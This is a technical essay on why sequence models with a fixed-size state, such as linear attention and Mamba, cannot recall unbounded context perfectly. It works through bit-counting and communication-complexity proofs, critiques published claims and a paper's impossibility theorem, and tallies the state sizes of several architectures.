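# Why fixed-state, linear-time models cannot have perfect recall over unbounded context, and how to judge claims that they do

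## How sequence models remember, and what a claim of perfect recall says

A sequence model is a computer program that reads a series of items in order and computes an output from them. Language models, which read text and continue it, are the best-known example. A sequence model can use an early part of its input later only if it has stored the relevant information. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, stores something for every item it reads, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent models, which include state space models such as Mamba and the linear attention family, store a block of numbers whose size never changes, so they need less computing power to run on long inputs. A memory of fixed size cannot hold every detail of an input that grows without limit, although some developers advertise these models as losing nothing. Explaining why this limit exists,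 and what it still allows, requires a few terms that people often confuse.

### Tokens, bits, weights and state

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than as individual letters. Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. This shortens the sequence about fivefold, according to *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a Goomba Lab essay by Mamba co-developer Albert Gu. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

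A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a memory of n bits can be in 2^n different states. Identifying one of V equally likely tokens takes log₂ V bits, or about 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) points out that a thousand 32-bit numbers can store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A trained model may not learn to use all of that capacity.

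A running model uses weights and a state. The weights are set during training and stay the same whatever text the model reads. The state is everything the model carries forward from the input it has read. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of small tests for model designs, illustrates the difference. If the key (1, 3, 5) goes with the value 2 in every training text, a model can store the link in its weights. If the same key goes with 2 in one text and 8 in the next, the model can get the answer only from its state.

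Some recent designs, such as Titans, store what they read by updating the weights of a small network as they read. These weights are part of the model's state because they change with the input and carry information from it forward. Zhou (2026) also counts them as state in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*.

A fixed-state model has a state with the same number of bits however long the input is. A growing-memory model has a state, or an attached store, that gets larger as the model reads more.

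### A cache of every token, or one block of numbers

Transformers carry their input forward through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three short lists of numbers, or vectors: a key, which works as a label; a value, which holds the content to pass on; and a query, which expresses what the current token needs from the earlier ones. The layer compares the query at step t with every key so far and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

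o_t = Σ_{i≤t} a_{t,i} v_i, where a_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_t · k_j)

Here q · k is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and the exponentials divided by their sum form the softmax function. (Practical versions also scale the dot products.) The model keeps every past key and value in a store called the KV cache, because every future query will need them. Hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel, but the result is the same as reading it token by token, because each position uses only itself and the positions before it.

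Each token adds 2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × vector length × bytes per number to the cache, where a head is one set of keys and values and the 2 covers keys plus values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts this at 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight transformer from Meta. At that rate, a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model's weights, and the cache would outgrow the weights at about 427,000 tokens. Sharing keys between heads or compressing them reduces the bytes per token, but the cache still grows linearly with the length of the text.

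Linear attention avoids the cache by giving up the exponential. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, noticed that if a plain dot product measures the match, the output is Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i, and the query, being the same in every term, can move outside the sum. What is left inside does not depend on the query at all, so the model can add it up as it reads:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

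The product k vᵀ is a table with one row for each number in the key and one column for each number in the value. S_t is the running total of those tables, and its size never changes. The original version also passes queries and keys through a simple function and keeps a running sum of keys to normalise the output, which adds one more vector to the state. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) uses the simpler form above, which is enough for the argument. Later designs can also use a forget gate or the delta rule to erase or correct old entries, in a matrix of the same size.

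Suppose a model stores the value v₁ = (4, 7) under the key k₁ = (1, 0), then v₂ = (3, 5) under k₂ = (0, 1). The keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). After the first pair, the rows of S are (4, 7) and (0, 0). After the second, they are (4, 7) and (3, 5). Querying with q = k₂ returns exactly the second row, (3, 5), and querying with q = k₁ returns the first, (4, 7).

Softmax attention does slightly worse on this toy example. With the query k₂, the two dot products are 0 and 1, so the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the output is a blend of the two values, roughly (3.27, 5.54). A query ten times as long fixes this by putting 0.99995 of the weight on the right value. The cache's advantage is that it grows as pairs accumulate. After 1,000 pairs of this size, the cache holds 4,000 numbers, while S still holds four.

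Those four numbers cannot store a third pair without interference. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) gives the general rule that retrieval is free of interference only if the keys are orthogonal, and a space of d dimensions can hold at most d such keys. With more than d keys, a query returns the wanted value plus a remainder from the other pairs, called crosstalk, which *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats as noise.

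Goomba Lab's essay describes the KV cache as a kind of state too, and compares transformers to databases and recurrent models to brains. Gu calls the analogy superficial, but it fits the fact that a recurrent model can access what it has read only through its fixed block. The model can't recover a detail that is no longer in the block unless someone supplies the text again.

### Four quantities that "efficient" can refer to

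Total time is the computation a model needs for a whole input, and per-step time is the computation it needs to process or produce one token. The state and the weights both take up memory, but only the state holds the input. For n tokens, the attention part of each design scales as follows.

| | Transformer with KV cache | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | grows as n² | grows as n |
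| Per-step cost | grows as n | constant |
| Size of state | grows as n | constant |
| Number of weights | constant | constant |

The square in the first row follows from the second row because, as Jelassi and colleagues note, if each new token takes computation proportional to the length of the text so far, n tokens take on the order of n². Katharopoulos and colleagues give a higher per-step figure for transformers, the square of the current length, which applies when a model recomputes attention for all earlier tokens at each step instead of caching their keys and values.

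A linear-time model's total computation grows in proportion to input length, so its computation per step stays constant. This does not imply a fixed state. A program that appends each incoming token to a list does a constant amount of work per token, but its memory grows forever. People probably treat the two properties as one because linear attention has both. A fixed state does limit the computation per step, however long the input is. Finitely many possible states and a finite vocabulary allow only finitely many different updates, and no step can take longer than the slowest of them. That limit can be very high. A model that spent an hour on every token would still run in linear time. Jelassi and colleagues define their class of fixed-state models by the size of the state alone, with no restriction on the number of weights or the time an update takes.

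Adding weights does not give a model more room to store its input either. When Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the parameter count of small linear-attention models and kept the state size fixed, the number of items the models could recall changed comparatively little.

### Three tests of recall

Researchers measure recall with artificial tasks because in ordinary text it is hard to tell whether a model remembered something or guessed it. Three tasks are common, and they place very different demands on the model's memory.

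In the copying task, the model reads a sequence and then a marker that means "repeat". After 8 3 6 1 and the marker, the correct output is 8 3 6 1. Jelassi and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a single token differs. The model therefore has to remember the whole input, so for L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V, its state must hold L × log₂ V bits.

Associative recall is a task in which a model reads key-value pairs and must then give the value that belongs to a key. In an example from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), the model reads A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and must then answer 4 for A, 6 for C, 1 for F, 2 for E and 3 for B. A natural-language example, from Lindqvist and Orvieto, is reading that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen and later saying where the notebook is. Results depend heavily on the setup. Older versions asked one question per sequence and used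 a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Several attention-free designs solved them perfectly but still trailed transformers at recalling phrases from earlier in real text. *Zoology* introduced a version with many queries and a large vocabulary because the older versions did not reveal this gap.

The third task, "needle in a haystack", hides one fact in a long stretch of irrelevant text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) inserts a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" among essays and asks for the number at the end. With several needles and a question about each, the task becomes associative recall again. With one needle, it requires very little memory. A seven-digit number takes about 23 bits to store, and a model that has learned to detect odd sentences about magic numbers can discard everything else, whether the haystack has a thousand tokens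 or a million. Almost all of the 17 models tested in *RULER* were nearly perfect on the single needle, but their scores dropped sharply on harder tasks as the input grew.

### Taking the claim apart

The claim at issue is that a model can have perfect recall over unbounded context while using a fixed amount of computation per token. For example, Contquant Labs' *Research preview*, an undated web page for an architecture named Variational Linear Attention, claims "O(N) runtime, constant memory, zero information loss". O(N) means that total time grows in proportion to the input length N. Readers need five missing details to judge a claim like this.

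Perfect recall, taken strictly, means returning any requested part of the input exactly, when the request comes only after the model has read the input. The timing matters because a model that knows the question in advance can save the one relevant item and ignore the rest. The kind of input matters too, because ordinary prose is partly predictable. A language model that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested got about half the tokens of a 4,096-token passage right without having seen the passage before, given the correct preceding tokens at each step. Only incompressible input, such as random tokens, which have no description shorter than themselves, prevents guessing from raising the score. Success on one recall task also does not ensure success on another. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found that recurrent layers able to recall 32 pairs fell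 to chance on 4 pairs scattered among distractors. Better training fixed this without any change to the architecture, so the cause was not too little memory, but the score on the first task would not have predicted the failure on the second.

Perfect recall also means recall without errors. Contquant Labs claims "zero information loss" but reports a retrieval accuracy of 91.8% on the same page. Whatever that figure measures, it is not perfect recall. Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved at 90%, which is reasonable for comparing designs but far too loose for a claim of perfect recall. Per-token accuracy also makes performance on long answers look better than it is. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of tokens right would copy 1,000 tokens without an error about once in 23,000 attempts.

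True results most easily turn into false claims when they concern context length. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small model with 32 KiB of state to remember 32 pairs, and it reached 99.95% accuracy when choosing among the values in the sequence. Accuracy stayed near perfect when Larson extended the context to 1,798 tokens, but the added tokens were filler and contained no new pairs. Choosing among 32 values takes 5 bits, so the answers amount to at most 160 bits at either length, while the state holds 262,144 bits. Larson states this plainly, but a reader who sees only "near-perfect recall at 1,798 tokens" could easily take it to mean recall of all 1,798 tokens. No such test can establish unbounded recall, which requires that the amount to be remembered grow with the input and that there be no length beyond which recall fails.

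The remaining two parts are the time and the memory the model uses, and anyone making the claim has to state them separately. The time figure should include answering the request as well as reading the input. The memory figure should include everything that persists: caches, files on disk, any database used alongside the model, and the original text if the model can go back to it.

Fixed memory rules out perfect recall over unbounded context, because a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a fixed number of inputs. Fixed time per token does not rule it out on its own, since a model can write each token to a growing store and look items up there with little computation. Zhou's proof uses only the limit on state, though the paper can give the impression that the limit on computation also matters. Zhou presents constant computation per step, constant state and recall that grows with the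 input as a triangle of properties, any two of which a model can have together. The example meant to combine constant state with full recall is a model that rescans the whole input for each query, reading it from external storage that Zhou does not count as state. Under the definition used here, that storage is state, so the example is a growing-memory model.

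## Proof that a fixed number of bits cannot hold an unbounded input

A model whose entire state is 8 bits can be in only 2^8 = 256 different states, whatever it has read. There are 512 possible nine-bit strings, so at least two of them must leave the model in the same state. From then on, the model cannot distinguish those two strings. When asked to copy its input, it gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

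Each of the 256 values leads to a single answer, which can be right for only one string, so the model copies at most 256 of the 512 strings correctly. It therefore succeeds on a random nine-bit string at most half the time and on a random ten-bit string at most a quarter of the time, and each further bit halves this limit. Better training can change which strings the model gets right, but it can't raise their number above 256.

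### Copying a whole input

Jelassi and colleagues proved the general form of this. Their model has a finite set S of possible states, a rule u that computes the next state from the current state and the next token, and a rule r that computes an output token from the state. The input consists of L random tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, followed by a marker that asks for a copy. The theorem is that the model copies the input exactly with probability at most

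|S| / D^L

where |S| is the number of possible states.

The model's whole answer depends on the input only through s, the model's state after it reads the marker. The first output token is r(s). The model then reads that token back in, which moves it to the state u(s, r(s)), and this state determines the second token. Repeating this step shows that s determines all L tokens of the answer. Each state therefore leads to only one answer, which is correct for at most one input, so the model answers correctly on at most |S| of the D^L equally likely inputs.

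A state of B bits has 2^B possible values, which turns the bound into 2^(B − L log₂ D). The exponent is the number of bits in the state minus the number of bits in the input. For example, a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, and each random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 15.61 bits. A random text of 2,050 tokens therefore contains just under 32,000 bits, so the theorem allows a perfect copy. At 2,051 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 42,000, and at 2,060 tokens it is below 1 in 10^46.

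Language models often pick their output tokens at random, but the bound still holds. If the random choices are fixed in advance, the model is deterministic and the bound applies to it. Because the bound holds for every set of choices, it also holds for the average over them.

The proof holds for any functions u and r, including nonlinear updates, however much computing time they take. Adding weights does not avoid the limit either, because the weights are the same for every input and so hold no information about which input arrived.

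The same limit applies to transformers, but their state grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies random text by finding the earlier place where its last few output tokens occurred and outputting the token that followed. It fails only if the text repeats one of those short sequences, which is rare in random text. Its memory grows in proportion to the input, up to logarithmic factors, and by the theorem no model could use much less. So no compression method can stop the KV cache from growing if the model must copy random text exactly.

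### Recalling one item on request

Perfect recall seems to require less than a full copy of the input. A user asks for one item, and the answer may be only a few bits long, so perhaps a small state could be enough for an input of any length.

The proof uses INDEX, a problem from communication complexity, which is the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something together. Alice holds a string x of n bits, and Bob holds a position i between 1 and n. Alice, who does not know i, sends Bob a single message, and Bob must name the bit at position i. In the standard version, given for instance in *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025), Bob only has to be right with probability at least 2/3, but the length of the message must still be proportional to n.

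Alice's message is the same whichever position Bob is interested in, so if Bob is always right, he can use that one message to work out every bit of the string. Different strings must therefore have different messages, and telling 2^n strings apart takes n bits.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, applied this to recurrent models. Alice runs the model over x and sends Bob the state. Bob loads the state into his own copy of the model, enters his question and reads the answer. If the model always answers correctly, its state is a valid message for INDEX, so the state needs at least n bits. A user may ask only one question, but the state must hold enough information to answer any question the user could ask.

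Associative recall is no easier, because Alice can write her string as key-value pairs with the positions as keys and the bits as values. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a recurrent model that stores m numbers of p bits each needs m × p ≥ N to look up any position in a sequence of length N, and that the same inequality holds for associative recall. Wen and colleagues trace INDEX to 1980 work by Munro and Paterson on programs that read their data once and can store only a little of it.

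### Allowing for errors

Real models make mistakes, and a user might accept a few if the input could then be unlimited in length. To calculate how much longer the input can be when some errors are allowed, let it contain n values, each chosen independently and uniformly from V symbols, and let e be the fraction of questions the model answers wrongly.

Suppose Alice wants Bob to end up with all n values, without errors. She sends him the state, which takes B bits. Bob puts every question to the model and gets a list with some wrong entries. Alice can run the same model, so she knows which entries are wrong and can send corrections. Marking each entry as right or wrong takes h(e) bits per entry on average if she encodes the marks efficiently, where

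h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy. For each wrong entry she must also pick out the true value from the V − 1 others, which takes log₂(V − 1) bits. Her total is B + n[h(e) + e log₂(V − 1)]. No code can convey n random values in fewer than n log₂ V bits on average, so

n [log₂ V − h(e) − e log₂(V − 1)] ≤ B.

Textbooks reach the same line through Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can still be about a value after guessing it with error rate e. Write H(v) for the entropy of the n values, H(v | s) for what remains uncertain about them once the state s is known, and I(v; s) for the information the state carries about them. Then

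n log₂ V = H(v) = I(v; s) + H(v | s) ≤ B + n[h(e) + e log₂(V − 1)].

The state cannot carry more information than it has bits, which gives the B, and Fano's inequality applied to each value gives the rest.

*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives this proof for INDEX, where each value is a single bit. With V = 2, the last term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0, and at Bob's permitted error rate of 1/3 the inequality becomes B ≥ 0.082n. A model needs a state of at least 81,700 bits to answer questions about a million random bits with two-thirds accuracy, compared with the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

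The earlier example has a larger vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a state of 32,000 bits. At an error rate of 10%, each value requires 15.61 − 0.47 − 1.56 = 13.58 bits, so the state can support at most 32,000 / 13.58, or 2,356 values. The limits for other error rates are as follows.

| Error rate | Largest possible number of values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,050 |
| 1% | 2,081 |
| 10% | 2,356 |
| 50% | 4,702 |
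| 90% | 29,304 |

Allowing one error per hundred answers raises the limit by 31 values. Allowing errors in half the answers only slightly more than doubles it. A crude method allows nearly as long a list. It stores 2,050 values exactly and guesses the other 2,050, so it is right about half the time on a list of 4,100. The limit disappears only at an error rate of 1 − 1/V, which blind guessing achieves with no memory. At any lower error rate, the limit is a fixed number of values, and a long enough input will exceed it.

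### The premises, and what happens without them

The proof rests on five premises and no longer applies if any one of them is dropped. Some ways of dropping a premise are useful in practice, but others only move the memory somewhere harder to see.

The proof counts the possible states, so it requires finite precision. With unlimited precision, a single number s could hold an input of any length. Suppose s starts at 0 and becomes (s + x)/2 whenever a bit x arrives. After the bits 1, 1, 0, it has gone from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.375, which in binary is 0.011, the input with the newest bit first. The only weight this requires is the rational number 1/2. But s gains a binary digit for every bit it receives, so storing it takes memory that grows with the input. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it holds at most about the last 24 bits. Theorists often let precision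 grow slowly with the input, and Wen and colleagues allow each number on the order of log n bits for inputs of length n. That growth is still far too slow to avoid the limit, because their result covers every state whose size grows more slowly than n.

**Incompressible input.** If the input follows a pattern, the weights can supply the pattern. For example, a document that lists the digits of π takes up no state, because a fixed-length program can compute any digit on request. In Zhou's simpler example, all n values are the same, so the state needs to hold only one. In general, the entropy of the input replaces n log₂ V in the inequality, so a given state can hold more ordinary prose than random text. But if each new page adds information the model could not have predicted, the total eventually exceeds B.

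The proof assumes that the question comes after the text. If Alice knew i, she would need to send only one bit. Likewise, a model that receives the key first needs only about 16 bits on top of the key to store a value from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however long the text is. A test that puts the question before the text therefore reveals very little about memory.

**A single reading.** If the model reads the text a second time after the question has arrived, the question is no longer unknown during that reading. *Just read twice* (2024) uses repeated prompts to improve recall in recurrent models. The proof still applies if the question arrives only after both readings, because the model still ends up in one of 2^B states. A copy that the system keeps for the second reading counts as state, and if the user pastes the text in again, it was stored on the user's computer. *Simple linear attention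 language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) includes the single-reading premise in its definition of a recurrent model, in which each state may depend only on the input that came before it. This excludes designs that need the entire sequence for every step.

The proof applies only when the number of distinct items to remember grows with the input. Suppose the keys are the 26 letters, the values are digits, and the input is an endless series of assignments such as K 7, B 2, K 4. A table with one slot per letter, each holding a digit or a mark for "empty", has 11^26 possible contents and fits in 90 bits. If every new assignment overwrites the old one, the table gives the current value of any letter without error after any number of assignments. This is exact recall over unbounded length in a fixed state, and it is consistent with the proof because there are never more than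 26 values to remember. Recall is no longer exact if questions can also ask about earlier assignments, such as the value K had three assignments ago or the thousandth assignment in the series, because the number of possible questions then grows with the input.

The table matters for judging real claims because many useful tasks resemble it. A program that tracks the current balances of a fixed set of accounts can run forever in constant memory. Its developer could truthfully advertise perfect recall of balances over unlimited input, but not of transactions.

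### Longer reasoning, retrieval and one attention layer

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning, but this cannot restore a detail that a model with a small state has lost. Wen and colleagues proved that, on long enough inputs, any recurrent model whose state grows more slowly than the input fails at four tasks, however long it reasons. The tasks are finding the token at a given position, associative recall, completing a phrase from its opening tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times.

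Bob reasons from only the state and his question, so his notes, however long, can contain nothing about Alice's string that the state did not already contain. But if a model takes notes while it is still reading and can look them up later, those notes are a growing store and count as state.

Reasoning steps do give a recurrent model more time to compute. Wen and colleagues also proved, under an assumption that most complexity theorists believe, that a small recurrent model can solve some problems with reasoning steps that it cannot solve without them. These problems need a lot of computation but little storage.

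The memory limit also affects tasks that do not look like recall. One example, from Wen and colleagues, is deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two of its points. The model reads the graph as a list of edges. Alice turns her bits into a graph with two hubs, joining point a to the first hub if her a-th bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1, which makes two separate stars. Bob then adds an edge between points k and k + 1. This edge joins the stars into a tree if the two points belong to different stars; otherwise it closes a loop and leaves the stars apart. So if Bob knows whether the graph is a tree, he knows whether bits k and k + 1 differ. Since Alice does not know k, her message must contain enough information to answer this for every neighbouring pair, which takes almost as many bits as the string itself.

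Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba models and transformers on graphs built this way, with 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither kind of model learned the task without reasoning steps. With reasoning steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew, while the transformers did consistently better. This is consistent with the researchers' theory, as they say, but the theorem cannot explain Mamba's decline at this size, because a 64-point graph encodes only 62 bits, which two 32-bit numbers could hold. The Mamba models probably failed to learn a good way of using their state.

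A second experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with several Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contain the answer. Wen and colleagues compared a transformer of 1.3 billion parameters with a Mamba model and a hybrid of similar size, on 350 questions that all three could answer from the right paragraphs alone. They then mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs. All three models got worse, Mamba by the most, and the hybrid did much better than Mamba with only four attention layers. Accuracy stayed stable for all three when the useful paragraphs came just before the question. The difficulty was therefore in retaining the right paragraphs before knowing the question, as in INDEX, and not in length alone.

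Either of two changes removes the limit in theory. The first lets the model write a search pattern. An outside program looks for the pattern in the original text and appends the match to what the model reads next. To find the hundredth token, for example, the model writes a pattern that skips 99 tokens and captures the next one. The second change adds a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent layers. With either change, a recurrent model of constant size can solve all four recall tasks and the tree problem, and with enough reasoning steps it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time.

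Both additions work by keeping the input. The search program needs the full text, and the attention layer needs a key and a value for every token. Wen and colleagues also show that a model could not find a token by position using a tool that only returns the token following a given token. If every second token in the text is the same filler, the tool returns filler for almost every request, which gives the model no information about the other tokens.

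### Zhou's impossibility triangle

In May 2026, Zhou presented the limit as a conflict between three properties of a model of width d. Efficiency means that processing one token costs at most p(d) operations. Compactness means that the state never exceeds q(d) bits. Here p and q are polynomials that do not depend on the input length T. Strong recall means that, for some constant γ > 0 and some error rate ε below 1 − 1/V, the model can recall γT key-value pairs from every sufficiently long input. According to the theorem, no model has all three properties, and a model with the first two can recall at most

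q(d) / [(1 − ε) log₂ V − 1]

pairs.

The proof uses Fano's inequality. The state carries at most q(d) bits of information about the values. Recalling one value at error rate ε requires at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits, and because the values are independent, recalling n values requires at least n times as many. Dividing q(d) by the number of bits required per value gives the upper bound on n. The proof doesn't use the limit p(d) on computation per token, so a fixed-state model cannot gain full recall by computing for longer on each token.

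Zhou's example of full recall with a fixed state is a model that rereads its input from outside storage. This example also conflicts with Zhou's own definitions, in which a model computes its answer only from the state and the question. To consult the input, the model would need to have it in its state. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou does count an external database as part of the state. The efficiency condition also has a gap, because it limits the computation needed to update the state but not the computation needed to answer. Read literally, it would classify the rereading model as efficient.

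Three further details need repair, though none of them rescues a claim of perfect recall.

The bound uses a shortened form of Fano's inequality that fails at high error rates. Its denominator can be negative, although Zhou states that it is positive for every vocabulary of four or more symbols. With a vocabulary of V = 4 and an error rate of ε = 0.6, which the theorem permits, the denominator is 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, and the bound gives no limit. For V = 32, the size in Zhou's experiments, the denominator reaches zero at an error rate of 80%, although the theorem is meant to hold up to almost 97%. Replacing the short form with the full expression, log₂ V − h(ε) − ε log₂(V − 1), restores the theorem because the full expression stays positive over the whole range. For V = 4 and ε = 0.6, it is about 0.08.

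The choice of keys causes a bigger problem. Zhou's task draws n different keys from the vocabulary, each a single token, so n cannot exceed V. But strong recall requires γT pairs at every large T. Once T exceeds V/γ, there are too few keys to set the task, so no model has strong recall, not even a transformer. A table with one slot per token would solve every version of the task that can exist. For V = 32, the table needs 162 bits, while the fixed-state models in Zhou's main comparison have 65,536. The theorem needs an unlimited supply of keys. The keys could be positions, as in INDEX, or strings of several tokens that get slightly longer as the number of pairs rises.

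Compactness excludes numbers that hold unlimited information, because it limits the number of bits in the state. Zhou relies on an additional axiom, numerical stability, to exclude them. This axiom limits how far one update can push two nearby states apart, but it does not limit how much a state can store. The update (s + x)/2 satisfies the axiom because it halves the distance between any two states, yet with unlimited precision the state still stores the entire input. Zhou's argument tracks how long a difference in the starting state survives, but new input enters at every step after the start.

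Zhou also writes that no formal statement or proof of the limit had appeared before, but Jelassi and colleagues published one in 2024. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* and *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, from the same year, also contain proofs. Zhou cites the latter as the closest earlier work and describes it as lacking an impossibility result, but its appendix derives one from INDEX for any recurrent model that solves associative recall.

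Zhou's use of the bound is sounder than its presentation. Some earlier work had described Titans and a similar design, TTT, as combining constant compute per token, constant memory and full recall. Zhou replies that the network these models update while reading has a fixed number of weights at a fixed precision. The number of weights times the bits per weight gives the size of the state, which limits how much the model can recall, however well the training works.

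## Counting the bits in an architecture's state

To apply the proof to a particular model, list everything the model carries from one token to the next, count the numbers in that list, and multiply by the bits each number takes up. The result is B, the size of the state in bits. A random token from a vocabulary of size V contains log₂ V bits, so perfect recall is impossible for any input longer than

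B / log₂ V

tokens. If a few wrong answers are acceptable, Fano's inequality gives a slightly higher limit.

Take a linear-attention model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, where each head keeps a 64 by 64 matrix of 16-bit numbers:

24 × 16 × 64 × 64 = 1,572,864 numbers

1,572,864 × 16 = 25,165,824 bits

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a random token contains 14.97 bits, so the model can recall at most about 1.68 million random tokens.

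### The same memory as a KV cache

A transformer with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 stores 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers in its KV cache for every token, or 786,432 bits at the same precision. The KV cache for 32 tokens would fill the 25 million bits that could hold 1.68 million random tokens.

The gap exists because a KV cache takes up far more space than the information in it requires. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, points out that the tokens determine every key and value, since a transformer with fixed weights always computes the same vectors from the same text. The cache therefore contains no information that the text does not. A random token contains 15 bits of information, but its keys and values take up 786,432 bits of storage, about 52,500 times as much as necessary.

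The extra space saves computation. Each layer already has its keys and values, so a query can find an earlier token with one round of comparisons. A program could instead store only the token IDs, at 15 bits each, and rerun the transformer to rebuild the cache before every answer. This would fit 1.68 million tokens into the same memory but would be extremely slow.

The state can hold 32 tokens in one bulky format or 1.68 million in the most compact format possible. A claim that recall is impossible has to use the larger figure, because a fixed-state model doesn't have to store its input the way a transformer does. Neither figure predicts what a trained model will recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a capacity between the two, about one recalled pair per 32 to 36 numbers of state, in single layers trained for the task.

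### What each family carries forward

The table lists the main part of one layer's state and the smaller items that are easy to miss. T is the number of tokens read so far.

| Family | Numbers in the main state, per layer | Also carried | Grows with input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | heads × N × P | recent inputs to a short convolution | no |
| Mamba-3 | heads × N × P | the previous token's input, accumulated rotation angles | no |
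| Linear attention | heads × key length × value length | a sum of keys, if the layer normalises its output | no |
| Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | heads × key length × value length | recent inputs to a short convolution | no |
| RWKV-7 | heads × key length × value length | the previous token's vector | no |
| Sliding window of w tokens | 2 × key-value heads × head length × w | the first few tokens, in some designs | no |
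| m memory tokens | m × numbers per memory token | the segment the model is reading | no |
| TTT, Titans | number of weights that change during reading | momentum, if the update uses it | no |
| Global attention | 2 × key-value heads × head length × T | nothing of note | yes |

**State-space layers.** The "state size" N listed in published Mamba configurations can be misleading because it is only one side of each head's state matrix. The other side is the head dimension P. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses N = 128, P = 64 and an expansion factor of 2, which makes the heads together twice as wide as the model. At a model width of 2,048, that gives 64 heads and 524,288 numbers per layer. Zhou's formula multiplies N by the model width but leaves out the expansion factor, so it would give half the correct size.

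Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, but this doesn't double the count, because its N real numbers already represent N/2 complex ones. One variant does up to four times as much arithmetic per token, but its state matrix is the same size, so its limit on exact recall is essentially unchanged. With N = 64, this variant predicted text as well as Mamba-2 did with N = 128. Its limit on exact recall is about half as high, so models that predict text equally well can differ in how much they can store.

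**Linear-attention and delta-rule layers** update their matrices differently, but the same formula gives their number of entries. Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix by one factor at each step. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each key dimension, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, and RWKV-7 also uses a list of factors. Each layer computes its factors from the current token and then discards them, so they don't increase the size of the state.

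The convolution adds to the state. Before updating its matrix, a Gated DeltaNet layer mixes each token's features with those of the last few tokens, so it has to store those earlier features. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes that they affect both what the layer reads from the matrix and what it writes there. They make up only about 2% of the state in the models counted below, but a copy of the state without them would be incomplete.

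**Sliding windows** need a second calculation, of how far back information can travel. Zhou limits the recall of a model with windows and recurrent layers to w items plus whatever the recurrent layers can hold. That is too low for a proven limit, because a vector in an upper layer can contain information about tokens that have already left the window, if it came from a lower layer whose window still included them. In a model with L window layers and no recurrent ones, information can travel back L × (w − 1) tokens. With 24 layers and a window of 4,096, that is 98,280 tokens, and the model cannot recall anything earlier unless it writes notes as it reads. If its width is 1,024, its cache has enough bits for 215 million random tokens, so the limit here comes from the reach of the windows rather than the number of bits.

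**Memory tokens** are a fixed set of vectors that a model passes from one segment of text to the next, or a fixed set of slots that it overwrites. Despite the name, each one can hold far more than one token's worth of information. Sixty-four vectors of 1,024 16-bit numbers contain about a million bits, enough in principle to store 70,000 random tokens.

**Memories trained while reading**, as in TTT and Titans, have the changing weights of a small network as their state. Gradient descent adjusts those weights as the text arrives. In the simplest case, the network is a single matrix S and the training goal is to make Sᵀk equal v. One gradient step then gives

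S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

where β is the step size. This is the delta rule, so a delta-rule layer is already a memory that trains while it reads. A larger network has more room. One with 64 inputs, 256 hidden units and 64 outputs has 32,768 weights (ignoring biases), eight times as many as a 64 by 64 matrix. Titans also carries momentum, a running average of past gradients with one number per weight, which doubles the count. Zhou counts only the weights.

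### Hybrids

Many recent models mix fixed-state layers with attention layers, and whether their total state grows depends on the kind of attention. A single global attention layer, which can look at every earlier token, makes the state grow with the input. Even a very small one, with one head that stores a 64-number key and a 64-number value at 16 bits per number, adds 2,048 bits per token, while a random token needs only about 15. The state therefore has enough bits for an input of any length, so the proof doesn't rule out perfect recall, although the model may still fail to achieve it.

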